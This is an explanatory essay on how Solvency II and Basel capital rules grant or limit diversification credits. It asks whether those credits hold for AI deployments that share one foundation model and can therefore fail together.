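# Diversification credit and common-mode failure in adding up AI risks

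## What a diversification credit is, and why shared AI models put it in doubt

A diversification credit is the amount by which a firm's combined capital requirement falls below the sum of its separate charges. Banks and insurers must hold capital, meaning money of their own that can absorb losses. Supervisors often set the minimum by calculating a charge for each risk as though the firm had no others (the stand-alone charge) and then combining the charges. The combined requirement is usually lower than their sum because separate risks rarely all cause losses in the same year. Solvency II, the European Union's law for insurers, and the Basel framework, the international standard for banks, both allow this reduction but limit it.

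The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because many uses of AI may run on one underlying model, and a fault in that model could affect all of those uses on the same day. A company responsible for a thousand uses of AI, or an insurer that covers them, would like to argue that they will not fail together, but that depends on how separate they are.

### Capital as a buffer against bad years

A lender knows that some borrowers will default every year. The Basel Committee, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), calls the average yearly loss the expected loss, and notes that banks treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it through prices and provisions. Capital covers the unexpected loss, which is the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed that average. Holding enough capital to survive the default of every borrower at once would tie up a great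 deal of money against a very unlikely event, so supervisors choose a small probability of failure that they will tolerate and set capital to match it.

Value at risk (VaR) turns that choice into an amount of money, the loss that a firm will exceed only with a stated small probability. Solvency II sets that probability at 0.5% in a year, which the directive's recitals express as ruin in no more than one case in 200. Suppose an insurer simulates 1,000 equally likely years and ranks the losses. Its VaR at the 99.5% level is the sixth-largest loss, since only five years, or 0.5%, are worse. Say the sixth-largest loss is 100 million, and the five worse years cost 110, 120, 150, 220 and 400 million.

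Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines it as the average of all potential losses beyond VaR. Here it is the average loss over those five years, or 200 million. If the worst year had cost 4 billion instead of 400 million, ES would rise to 920 million and VaR would not change. This difference matters for rare events that strike everything at once, because VaR can miss such an event if its probability is below the chosen threshold.

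### Two charges of 100

*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the text of Solvency II, defines diversification effects as the reduction in exposure when a better outcome on one risk can offset a bad outcome on another, provided the two are not fully correlated. *Insurers prepare for diversification benefit under Solvency II*, by Coelho, gives insurers' own example from life insurance, that policyholders can die sooner or live longer than expected but cannot do both.

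Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Storm claims from two neighbouring streets have a correlation near 1, while the correlation between storm claims and dental claims is near 0. A correlation parameter is the number a rule assigns to a pair of risks to set how fully their charges add up, and it need not equal their statistical correlation. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European insurance supervisors that later became EIOPA, advised choosing the parameter that brings the combined figure closest to the true 99.5% VaR of the two risks together. It warned that ordinary correlations often do this badly.

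For two stand-alone charges A and B, and a correlation parameter ρ, the usual formula is:

Combined charge = √(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

With A and B both at 100, the results are as follows.

| Correlation parameter | Under the square root | Combined charge | Credit | Credit as a share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | about 158 | about 42 | 21% |
| 0 | 20,000 | about 141 | about 59 | 29% |

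The credit is the sum of the undiversified charges, here 200, minus the diversified capital. The last column divides the credit by that sum, following a definition from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2015), the British professional body. Each charge can be drawn as an arrow 100 long, with the second starting where the first ends. With a parameter of 1, the arrows form a straight line and reach 200. With a parameter of 0, they meet at a right angle, and the distance from start to finish is the diagonal of a square with sides of 100, or about 141, so even in this case the second risk adds about 41 to the total.

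The parameter matters more as the number of risks grows. CEIOPS calculated that the combined total of five equal charges is 55% lower with a parameter of 0 than with a parameter of 1. Under the same formula, 1,000 charges of 1 each combine to 1,000 with a parameter of 1, about 501 with 0.25, and about 32 with 0. A firm with a thousand AI products would therefore have a large financial interest in which parameter is chosen.

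Combining risks should earn no credit when they are comonotone, meaning that they rise and fall in lockstep, as two policies on the same building do. The credit should shrink when risks have tail dependence, a tendency to be extreme at the same time, whatever their everyday correlation. CEIOPS cited the financial crisis then under way, in which credit spreads, property prices and share prices deteriorated together after showing no strong link in good times.

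### Own causes and shared causes

The Basel note explains why a large portfolio is safer than a small one and what limits that safety. As a portfolio of small loans grows, the risks specific to each borrower tend to cancel out, but adding loans does not reduce risks that affect many borrowers at once, such as a recession.

AI losses can be divided in the same way, using the deployment as the unit. A deployment is one organisation's use of a model for one purpose. An own-cause loss arises from one deployment's circumstances and is independent of losses at the others, such as when a shop loads an out-of-date price list into its customer-service chatbot and has to honour the prices. A shared-cause loss arises from something many deployments have in common. For example, an update to the underlying model could cause chatbots to give customers made-up refund terms, and hundreds of shops would face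 claims in the same week.

Engineers have worried about shared causes for much longer than AI developers have. They use the term common-mode failure for cases where one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail together. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, adds that the units fail in the same manner. A technician can cause such a failure by miscalibrating both the main pump and its backup. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, lists temperature, vibration, contaminants and poor maintenance among the everyday causes, and notes that such failures undermine the benefit of having a spare.

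Software is particularly exposed, because copying a program copies its faults. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes a closely related problem in digital control systems, common cause failure, in which a single event triggers one systematic fault, or several causally linked faults, in two or more systems at once. When the agency wrote, proving the absence of such faults was still a matter of debate among nuclear engineers. Whether the systems fail in the same manner makes little difference to the capital needed, since the losses add up either way. Insurers call this kind of exposure accumulation, meaning many policies that one event could trigger together, such as those on ten thousand houses along one hurricane coast.

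### One model beneath thousands of deployments

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products. The developer pays to train it once. Customers then access it over the internet and add their own instructions, data and software, so two products that appear unrelated can send requests to the same model. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), an agency's reporting system, a retailer's customer-service bot and an advertising company's campaign assistant would all connect through one platform at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The article also reports 11,900 customers above $100,000.

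In April 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. These customers are spread over several versions, since Amazon, which published the same figure, calls Claude a family of models. One customer may also run dozens of deployments or a single experiment, so the figure is not a count of deployments of one model. Its order of magnitude is still enough to show why the insurers' term "accumulation" fits.

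Intermediaries can hide the dependence on a shared model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) considers insurers that use foundation models in their own work. A language model might misclassify a threat of legal action as a lawsuit already filed, and the error would then enter several insurers' calculations at once. Buying from several vendors does not diversify this part of the risk if all the vendors build on one foundation model. According to the paper, sharing also has an advantage, because when the provider fixes a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

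A shared model can cause losses in ways other than giving faulty answers. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers a decline in model quality that makes every user's tasks consume more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and a malicious instruction that spreads through connected tools. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds a security hole in the provider's servers and a regulator's order to withdraw a model. It argues that these events differ from hurricanes and pandemics, which come from outside and have a measurable intensity. The point about outside triggers seems overdrawn, since a regulator's order is as external to an insurer as a storm is. The point about intensity is stronger, because nobody has an equivalent of wind speed for a faulty model.

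Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are the most pessimistic about diversification. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They study fleets of agents, AI systems that take actions such as moving funds or editing records, and conclude that agents on one base model fail comonotonically, so the fleet earns "essentially no diversification credit". Much of this follows from their setup, in which a common factor drives the failures and the numerical parameters are illustrative. They do accept that redundancy and diversification reduce the risk specific to each agent. How large that risk is compared with the shared risk remains open.

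*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* finds no loss history from which to estimate tail dependence for AI catastrophes, so it relies on analogies such as cloud outages and faults in the software supply chain. This lack of data would make it hard for an insurer to justify a diversification credit under Solvency II. An insurer that uses its own internal model must justify its diversification assumptions empirically and allow for any lack of diversification in extreme scenarios (EIOPA, *Diversification effects*).

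### Three questions under one name

The claim that AI risks diversify can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Suppose a hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's loan assistant and a shop's chatbot all run on the same model. Losses with causes specific to one deployment should earn a credit across deployments when added together, for the same reason that losses from unrelated borrowers do. Losses with a shared cause should earn much less. Assuming that all three deployments always fail together is probably too pessimistic, because a fault that corrupts medical abbreviations may not harm the shop. But a stolen access key or a sudden withdrawal of the model would affect all three, despite their different uses.

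A firm might instead split its deployments between models from different companies and ask for a credit across suppliers. This removes some shared risk, since a bug in one company's servers need not exist in another's. But if both companies trained their models on similar material by similar methods, the models may share weaknesses that no contract mentions, and an attack devised against one may succeed against the other. Nagaraj and Lee also raise the possibility that agents that defer to one another more heavily under stress can fail together even when they have no model in common. Researchers can measure how often models from different companies fail together, and counting suppliers is no substitute for doing so.

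A single deployment of one model might also cause different kinds of harm, such as leaking personal data, sending money to the wrong account and breaching a regulation. An attacker who takes control of the agent can cause both leaks and misdirected payments in an afternoon, even though the two look unrelated in an ordinary month and so might be given a low correlation parameter. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, attackers triggered about 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. The simulation's inputs are invented, so these figures carry no weight as forecasts, but they illustrate how harms with little everyday connection could occur together in the severe cases that capital is held to cover.

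Adding up risks in this way assumes that each harm can be expressed in money. Solvency II requires this by defining a risk measure as a function that assigns a monetary amount. Nagaraj and Lee reject the assumption for AI agents. They see no defensible way to convert between exposed customer records, dollars and compliance breaches, and they point out that a financial reserve cannot retrieve a stolen dataset. Courts and insurers do price such harms, so the assumption is workable for deciding how much compensation a firm must be able to pay, even though compensation may not repair the damage.

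No capital regime now grants or refuses a diversification credit for AI harms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes counterparts for AI developers to six mechanisms from Basel III, the current generation of the bank standards. The EU's AI Act, which is already law, recognises that harm can spread from a shared model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the act only if, among other conditions, the risk can propagate at scale across the value chain. The act attaches no capital charge to a finding of systemic risk, so there is not yet a charge that a credit could reduce.

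## How Solvency II turns a correlation matrix into lower capital

Under Solvency II, an insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula, whose parameters are the same for every firm, or with its own supervisor-approved model. The standard formula is easier to follow, because a reader can trace the source of the diversification credit with a calculator.

### From a shock to a charge

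The formula groups an insurer's main risks into five modules. Market risk covers changes in the value of investments, and counterparty default risk covers reinsurers, banks and other debtors that fail to pay. The other three modules cover the risks of the life, health and non-life insurance that the insurer sells. Most modules have sub-modules. Those for market risk are interest rates, shares, property, currencies, concentration in single issuers, and credit spreads, meaning the extra yield that investors demand on riskier bonds.

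Each stand-alone charge is a VaR, measured on the insurer's own funds (roughly assets minus liabilities). According to EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014), the 99.5% one-year target applies to every module and sub-module and to the total. For many risks, the rules prescribe a sudden shock, and the insurer calculates how much its own funds would fall. The law firm Ashurst gives the standard shock for the lower-risk class of shares as a fall of 39%, before an adjustment for recent market movements. An insurer with 200 million of these shares and nothing to offset the fall would have a charge of 78 million. Other charges come from formulas, which can also cover policies the insurer expects to sell over the next 12 months.

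### The five-module matrix

The directive combines the module charges into a figure called the Basic Solvency Capital Requirement (Basic SCR):

Basic SCR = √( Σ Corr(i,j) × SCR(i) × SCR(j) )

Here SCR(i) is the charge for module i, and Corr(i,j) is the correlation parameter for modules i and j. The sum covers every combination of i and j, including each module with itself. With two modules, it reduces to the formula for two charges in the previous section. Annex IV of the directive, which CEIOPS reproduced in its 2010 advice, sets the parameters.

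| | Non-life | Life | Health | Default | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-life | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Life | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Health | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Market | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If an insurer has a charge of 100 in every module, each product of two charges is 10,000, so the amount under the square root is 10,000 times the sum of the 25 numbers in the matrix. The diagonal entries add up to 5 and the rest to 4.5, so the amount under the square root is 95,000. The square root is about 308, compared with a simple sum of 500, so the credit is about 192, or 38%.

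The total would be 500 if the parameter for every pair were 1, and about 224 if it were 0, which is the 55% reduction that CEIOPS calculated for five equal charges. The Annex IV parameters produce a total of 308, so this insurer gets about 69% of the credit it would earn if the formula treated all five modules as uncorrelated. Changing a single parameter has a smaller effect. For example, raising the one for life and non-life from 0 to 0.25 would increase the total from 308 to 316.

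The credit also depends heavily on how evenly the total is spread across the charges, because an insurer with one dominant risk has little to diversify it against. If market risk accounts for 400 of the 500 and the other four modules for 25 each, the same matrix gives a total of 429 and a credit of only 14%.

A credit of 38% also means the insurer no longer holds the full charge for any single risk. One standard way to split the 308 is by how strongly the total responds to each charge, which assigns about 57 to the life module. If life losses followed a normal distribution, 57 would cover them in about 93 years out of 100, whereas the full charge of 100 would cover them in 199 years out of 200. In the worst years for life insurance, the insurer relies on capital held for its other risks, which works as long as losses from those risks do not use up that capital in the same year.

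### Credits at every level, and one charge without any

An insurer has usually received diversification credits before it reaches the five-module matrix, because the formula repeats the calculation at each level of a tree of sub-risks. Earthquake cover, an example in EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024), has several levels. The insurer starts with its exposure in each zone of a country (France has 92 zones and Belgium nine), combines the zones into a national figure, and then combines the countries. The result feeds into catastrophe risk, which feeds into the non-life module.

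Suppose an insurer has charges of 100 each for shares, property and credit spreads. The correlation parameters are 0.75 for shares with property, 0.75 for shares with spreads and 0.5 for property with spreads, so the three charges combine to about 265. If the insurer also has a life charge of 200, the parameter of 0.25 between market and life brings the total to about 369. The four original charges add up to 500, so the overall credit is about 131, a little over a quarter of which arises inside the market module.

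The design of the tree also determines what counts as a separate risk, and EIOPA notes that more risks generally produce more credit. With a correlation parameter of 0.25 for every pair, two charges of 50 combine to about 79, while ten charges of 10 combine to about 57. A capital rule for AI would face this problem even before anyone estimated a correlation. A company that listed each of its chatbots as a separate risk could report a lower total than one that listed them as a single risk, even if the chatbots were identical.

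The matrix excludes operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, systems and staff, and from external events. The formula adds the operational risk charge in full after combining the five modules, with no diversification credit. If the insurer with five charges of 100 also has an operational charge of 30, its requirement rises from 308 to 338. A later adjustment for deferred taxes, unrelated to diversification, can reduce the figure.

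The standard formula could therefore treat the same AI fault in two different ways. If an insurer's own claims-handling system makes expensive mistakes, the loss counts as operational risk and gets no diversification credit. If the insurer has sold liability cover to a hundred companies whose systems make those mistakes, the loss counts as non-life underwriting risk, where the formula allows credit at several levels. The formula thus allows credit in the case where losses have more scope to accumulate.

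### How supervisors chose the parameters

The square-root formula is exact for standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. CEIOPS explained that the formula also gives the correct combined VaR if the losses average zero and follow a normal distribution or another elliptical distribution. Many insurance losses do not meet these conditions, because they are skewed, reinsurance cuts off their upper end, or they tend to become extreme together.

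The method that CEIOPS advised therefore works backwards from the correct total. For two risks X and Y with an average loss of zero, the best parameter ρ is the one that brings the following error as close to zero as possible:

VaR(X+Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)² − 2ρ × VaR(X) × VaR(Y)

For a single pair, setting the error to zero gives the answer directly:

ρ = [VaR(X+Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)²] / [2 × VaR(X) × VaR(Y)]

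CEIOPS's example of two independent risks shows how much this number can differ from the ordinary correlation. Each risk has a slightly skewed loss distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reinsurance or hedging caps the loss at 0.2 above its average. Each risk reaches the cap in about 2% of years, so its 99.5% VaR is 0.2.

Since the risks are independent, one might expect a parameter of 0, which gives a combined VaR of 0.28. Simulation puts the true figure at about 0.34. The formula needs a parameter of 0.445 to reach it:

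(0.34² − 0.2² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.445

The gap arises because losses are capped. Each risk reaches its cap about four times as often as a one-in-200 event, so the worst combined years include many in which one risk is at its cap and the other is also having a bad year. The result is sensitive to the size of the cap, and raising it to 0.3 would require a negative parameter. CEIOPS considered a low parameter acceptable where supervisors believe that two risks are independent but do not know the shape of the losses. The example is relevant to AI liability cover because policy limits also cap losses. Even if an insurer could prove that two deployments fail independently, it would still not know which parameter to use.

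The method is awkward in practice because it needs the combined VaR that the formula is supposed to estimate. CEIOPS acknowledged that the standard formula mostly makes no explicit assumption about how losses are distributed or how they depend on each other. The same shock also affects insurers differently depending on their portfolios. With more than two risks, choosing the best parameter for each pair separately may not give the best estimate of the total.

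CEIOPS tested its approach on market risk, using a hypothetical typical European insurer whose market charges added up to 100, including 39 for shares and 29 for interest rates. It then estimated the combined VaR from 12 years of data, the longest period available for all the main risks. The data implied a credit of 17.3%, while the matrix CEIOPS had put out for consultation gave 16%. The figures are close, but 12 years of data cannot show whether a crisis like 2008 occurs once in 200 years or once in 30.

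The choice of data greatly affected the parameters for individual pairs. An earlier trial version of the formula used 0.25 for shares and credit spreads. CEIOPS looked at periods of market stress, when the two moved together much more closely, and proposed 0.75. For two charges of 100, that change raises the total from 158 to 187. Respondents to the consultation had objected to basing parameters on the financial crisis alone, so CEIOPS examined longer records. A minority of its members still opposed raising the parameter for shares and interest rates from 0, because of gaps in the evidence and the size of the effect on capital.

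### What an insurer's own model must show

The standard parameters aim at an average European insurer. A firm with an unusual mix of risks can apply to use an internal model, and the directive allows that model to count diversification if supervisors are satisfied that the system for measuring it is adequate. Article 234 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, the detailed rulebook beneath the directive, says when a system is adequate. As EIOPA lists them in its 2024 study, the conditions are cumulative:

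- The system identifies the key variables that drive dependence between risks.
- It takes account of non-linear dependence and of any lack of diversification in extreme scenarios.
- It reflects limits on diversification from ring-fenced funds, whose money is reserved for particular policyholders, and from matching adjustment portfolios, in which insurers hold assets to match long-term obligations.
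- It takes account of the characteristics of the model's risk measure.
- The insurer justifies the underlying assumptions on an empirical basis.

A low measured correlation is not enough to meet these conditions. An insurer that claims a credit between motor and liability insurance, for example, would have to consider that high inflation can increase the cost of claims in both, and show what happens to the credit when inflation is extreme. The empirical condition is the hardest to meet for rare events. EIOPA cites the lack of data and the use of expert judgement as reasons why diversification under stress is hard to quantify, and it expects insurers to justify that judgement.

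Internal models meet the conditions in different ways. Some keep the square-root formula and replace its parameters. Others simulate all the risks together over thousands of possible years and calculate the profit or loss in each. Many use a copula, a function that describes how the risks depend on each other, separately from how large each loss can be. Models can also make several losses depend on a common driver, such as inflation.

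Simulation can capture some combinations of events that the standard formula cannot. EIOPA gives the example of a natural catastrophe in the same year that the reinsurer covering it fails, which would cost the insurer more than the two events would separately. The square-root formula cannot produce a total above the sum of the charges as long as no correlation parameter exceeds 1. An insurer whose risks make each other worse could therefore have too little capital even if it received no diversification credit.

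### How far approved models disagree

Approval does not ensure that similar insurers receive similar credits. EIOPA began comparing the credits in 2020, using data from the end of 2019. Its team had 18 experts from its own staff and eight national supervisors. In the first phase, 17 insurance groups from 12 countries supplied data on their main risks, covering 88 individual insurers and eight groups. In the second phase, 22 groups supplied data on sub-risks, covering 99 individual insurers and ten groups. EIOPA left out diversification between countries and between companies within a group.

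Comparing insurers' diversification credits directly would be misleading, because an insurer with five equal risks will have a larger credit than one dominated by market risk, even if their models assume the same dependence between risks. One of EIOPA's tests avoids this problem by keeping an insurer's own loss distribution for each risk and recalculating its capital under the dependence assumptions of each other insurer in its peer group. If an insurer needs 1,000 million under its own assumptions and a median of 1,150 million under those of its peers, its model allows more diversification than theirs do.

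Differences between the dependence models changed capital requirements by 15–20% on average for life insurers and insurance groups. The spread was smallest for reinsurers. It was also smaller for non-life insurers than for life insurers, possibly because EIOPA treated all non-life risk as a single block in this test. On the report's web page, *Comparative Study on diversification in internal models* (2024), EIOPA calls the dispersion "sizeable" even for firms with similar business profiles.

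A spread of this size does not prove that any particular model is wrong. National supervisors investigated the outliers and could explain most of them by the insurer's mix of risks, its modelling choices or assumptions in EIOPA's own analysis. Some insurers had only one peer for comparison. One supervisor's use of the analysis led to a minor change in a model. EIOPA also found that companies within the same group, which often share a method, produced consistent results in 14 of 17 groups. This suggests that much of the spread between groups comes from their methods and not just from the test.

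EIOPA also counted how often pairs of risks were extreme together in the insurers' simulations. In one example, no simulated year had both risks above their 97th percentile. Two independent risks would both exceed that level in about nine of every 10,000 years, so in such a model the two risks would be extreme together less often than if they were independent. EIOPA marked pairs for further investigation if their simulations contained no joint events above the 98th percentile.

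The insurers in the study mostly modelled familiar risks, such as share prices, interest rates and mortality, and their models still differed substantially. AI failures have no comparable loss history, so models of the dependence between them would probably differ more.

### The 2025 amendments

The standard parameters can also change as evidence accumulates. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) lowers the correlation parameter between credit spreads and interest rates from 0.5 to 0.25 for insurers whose main interest-rate risk is a fall in rates. The parameter is 0 if a rise in rates is the greater risk, as Ashurst sets out. The change applies inside the market module, one level below the Annex IV matrix. With two charges of 100, the reduction to 0.25 lowers the combined charge from 173 to 158.

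The Commission relied on EIOPA's finding that the largest falls in interest rates did not coincide with the largest increases in credit spreads. In 2010 CEIOPS had examined the same pair and considered a correlation of 0.5 reasonable, especially because the two appeared more closely linked under stress. Supervisors reached different conclusions about two major financial risks within about a decade, despite having long price records for both.

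The European Commission lists the lower parameter among its "capital relief measures" and expects insurers to direct the capital released by the wider reform towards productive investment. The new parameter may well be more accurate, but regulators who want to encourage investment have another reason to prefer a lower figure. Governments that want to encourage AI adoption could face the same temptation when setting parameters for AI risks.

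The regulation also removes restrictions on diversification for matching adjustment portfolios. The Commission reasons that managing a portfolio separately does not make its risks more correlated with those of the rest of the insurer. The revised subsidence calculation applies the square-root formula first to zones within a region and then to regions. Insurers with internal models must adopt procedures to avoid relying too heavily on past data about climate-related risks, since it may predict future losses poorly.

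The Commission published the final text on 18 February 2026 as Delegated Regulation 2026/269, according to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The changes apply from 30 January 2027, a date that EIOPA (2026) repeated in July when it completed its own work on the review. Until then, standard-formula insurers exposed to falling rates must keep using 0.5.

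## How Basel limits the same credit

Solvency II combines an insurer's five main types of risk in one correlation matrix. The Basel rules for banks have no such matrix for combining the main types of risk. A bank can get a diversification credit within credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) and within market risk, but it then adds its totals for credit, market and operational risk without any further reduction.

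A bank with charges of 100 for credit risk, 20 for market risk and 30 for operational risk therefore needs 150. The insurers' square-root formula, with a parameter of 0.25 for every pair, would give about 119. In its reports, the bank multiplies each charge by 12.5 to express it as risk-weighted assets (RWA). It must hold capital of at least 8% of total RWA, which is again 150.

The plain sum withholds credit by treating the three risks as if they always struck together, but it is hard to say how much, because the three charges measure different things. The main credit formula covers losses in 99.9% of years, the market-risk models use expected shortfall over much shorter periods, and the operational charge has no stated probability. The total of 150 therefore doesn't correspond to any chosen chance of failure, unlike the insurers' requirement, which is set at 99.5%.

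Operational risk earns no diversification credit, even within its own total. An older "advanced" method let banks use their own estimates of the correlations between operational losses. According to Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, a consultancy's comparison of national rules, the Basel Committee abolished that method because supervisors doubted the models and their data, and because results varied too much between banks. The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income. Its rate rises with size, and is 12% on the first €1 billion of the income measure and 15% on the next €29 billion. Two banks that each have an income measure of €1 billion need €240 million of capital in total, but €270 million if they merge (assuming a neutral adjustment for past losses, as in the EU and UK), whereas a diversification credit would lower the total. A bank's losses from faults in its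 own AI systems would count as operational risk, as they would for an insurer.

### One shared factor and each borrower's own luck

For credit risk, a bank with supervisory approval estimates each borrower's probability of default and puts it into a formula from the rules. The formula rests on a simple picture of how borrowers fail. Each borrower's year has a result that combines one factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, with luck that is the borrower's own:

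Result = √R × shared factor + √(1 − R) × own luck

The shared factor and each borrower's luck are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. R is the correlation between any two borrowers' results. A borrower defaults if its result falls below a threshold, which is set so that the probability of default equals the bank's estimate. For a default probability of 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

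To find the capital needed at the 99.9% level, the formula sets the shared factor at −3.09, a value so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse. For a large company with a 1% default probability, the rules set R at about 0.19. The shared factor then contributes −1.36 to every borrower's result. That alone does not cause a default, but a borrower whose own luck is below −1.08 will now cross the threshold, and about 14% of borrowers have luck that bad. In a large portfolio, the bank can therefore expect about 14% of its loans to default in such a year. In general:

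Stressed default rate = N[ (N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

PD is the default probability, N gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value, and N⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

With a correlation of 0.9, the shared factor contributes −2.93, which is enough to push a borrower with average luck past the default threshold. Only borrowers whose own luck is above 1.91 avoid default, so about 97% default.

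The same figures give the size of the diversification credit. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans of 1 each and recovers nothing after a default. Each loan held alone would need capital of 1, because its 1% chance of default is greater than the 0.1% the rules allow. The stand-alone charges add up to 1,000.

| Correlation R | Stressed default rate | Loss on 1,000 loans | Credit against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
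| 0 | 1% | 10 | 99% |
| 0.19 | 14% | 140 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 421 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 972 | 3% |

The capital charge is smaller than the stressed loss because it excludes losses from the 1% of loans expected to default and allows for recoveries. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, the charge at a correlation of 0.19 is about 5.9 per 100 lent, before an adjustment for the length of the loan.

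The bank calculates this charge separately for every loan and adds the results. Each charge already includes the credit, which does not depend on what else the bank holds. According to the committee's 2005 explanatory note on the formula, this was a deliberate choice to keep the calculation simple enough to apply and supervise. The drawback is that the formula assumes a portfolio of very many small loans. A bank with ten large loans gets the same percentage credit as one with ten thousand small loans, although good and bad outcomes may not cancel out among only ten borrowers. The committee left such concentrations to supervisors' reviews of individual banks.

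Supervisors also set the correlation. For most companies it ranges from 0.12 for the riskiest to 0.24 for the safest. The rules multiply it by 1.25 for loans to regulated financial institutions with assets of at least $100 billion, and to unregulated ones of any size. The committee introduced the multiplier after the 2008 crisis because financial firms' fortunes are more closely linked than those of other companies. For a borrower with a 1% default probability, the multiplier raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.24 and the stressed default rate from 14% to nearly 18%. The capital charge rises by more than a quarter, even though the borrower is no more likely to default.

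Higher correlation can also reduce the capital required. At a default probability of 0.05%, the lowest that Basel lets banks assume for most companies, the stressed default rate is about 13% with a correlation of 0.9 but only 1.5% with a correlation of 0.99. This is because the formula looks at the worst year in 1,000, which mostly misses borrowers that almost always fail together and do so once in 2,000 years. Basel's own correlations for company loans are far too low for this to matter, but it would matter to anyone who used the formula for a rare fault that disables everything at once.

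### Three guesses at the correlation

The newer rules for market risk come from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which the committee began after the 2008 crisis exposed how little capital banks held against trading losses. Under these rules, banks can use a standardised approach or one based on their own models.

Under the standardised approach, a bank first measures how sensitive its holdings are to each price or rate and multiplies each sensitivity by a risk weight. It then combines the results using prescribed correlations, first within groups of similar risks, called buckets, and then across buckets in the same risk class. The seven classes are interest rates, shares, commodities, currencies and three kinds of credit spread. The bank adds the totals for the seven classes with no reduction for diversification between them.

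Because correlations can rise or fall in a crisis, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* requires the bank to do the calculation three times. The medium scenario uses the prescribed correlation parameters. The high scenario multiplies them by 1.25, capped at 1. The low scenario replaces each parameter ρ with the larger of 0.75ρ and 2ρ − 1. The bank adds up its charges under each scenario and uses the largest total.

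The low scenario exists because banks hedge. Suppose a bank owns two different shares, each with a weighted sensitivity of 100, and the correlation parameter between them is 0.6. The more closely the shares move together, the more the bank can lose. In another risk class, the bank holds a bond position of 100 and has bet against a similar bond to offset it, again with a parameter of 0.6. Here a high correlation protects the bank, which can lose more if the two bonds stop moving together.

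| Scenario | Parameter | Two shares | Bond and hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 | 170 | 105 | 275 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 179 | 89 | 268 |
| High | 0.75 | 187 | 71 | 258 |

Each scenario applies to the whole portfolio, so the bank needs 275 rather than the 292 it would need if it combined the worst result for the shares with the worst for the bonds.

A company liable for AI harms usually holds nothing that gains when those harms occur, so the high scenario would determine its charge. That scenario would offer only modest protection against a correlation set somewhat too low. In the example, it adds less than 5% to the charge for the two shares. It would offer no protection against a dependence that everyone has overlooked, because it multiplies the original correlation, and a pair of risks that the rules wrongly treat as uncorrelated stays uncorrelated in all three scenarios.

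### Half the credit from a bank's own model

A bank with approved models calculates the expected shortfall (ES) of its trading positions at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to calibrate the result to the 12-month period that would have been worst for its current portfolio, using a record that goes back to at least 2007. The model therefore uses correlations from a crisis. Within a broad class, such as shares or interest rates, the bank may use the correlations it finds in its data.

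Across classes, the rules accept only half of what the model finds. The bank calculates one ES with all the risks moving together, and another for each of the five broad classes with the other risks held still. It then takes the average of the diversified figure and the plain sum:

Modelled charge = 0.5 × diversified figure + 0.5 × sum of the class charges

If the diversified figure is 60 and the class charges add up to 100, the charge is their average, 80. The bank gets a credit of 20 instead of the 40 the model implied. If the classes fall together after all, the bank will be 20 short, rather than the 40 it would have been short with the full credit.

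With five independent classes of 20 each, the square-root formula would give a diversified figure of about 45. The half-weight rule raises this to 72, so the bank's credit is 28% instead of 55%. Even if a model showed no overall risk, the bank's charge would still be half the sum.

This rule lets supervisors apply the same scepticism to every bank's figure without having to estimate the correlation between, say, currencies and commodities. This uniformity is also a weakness, because the rule halves a credit whether it rests on 30 years of evidence or on a guess.

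Basel gives no further diversification credit when a bank adds up its charges. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), a bank usually multiplies the 60-day average of its modelled charge by at least 1.5, then adds a charge for risks it cannot model and another for defaults by companies and governments whose securities it trades. If the three charges average 80, 65 and 20 and the multiplier is 1.5, the requirement is 120 + 65 + 20, or 205.

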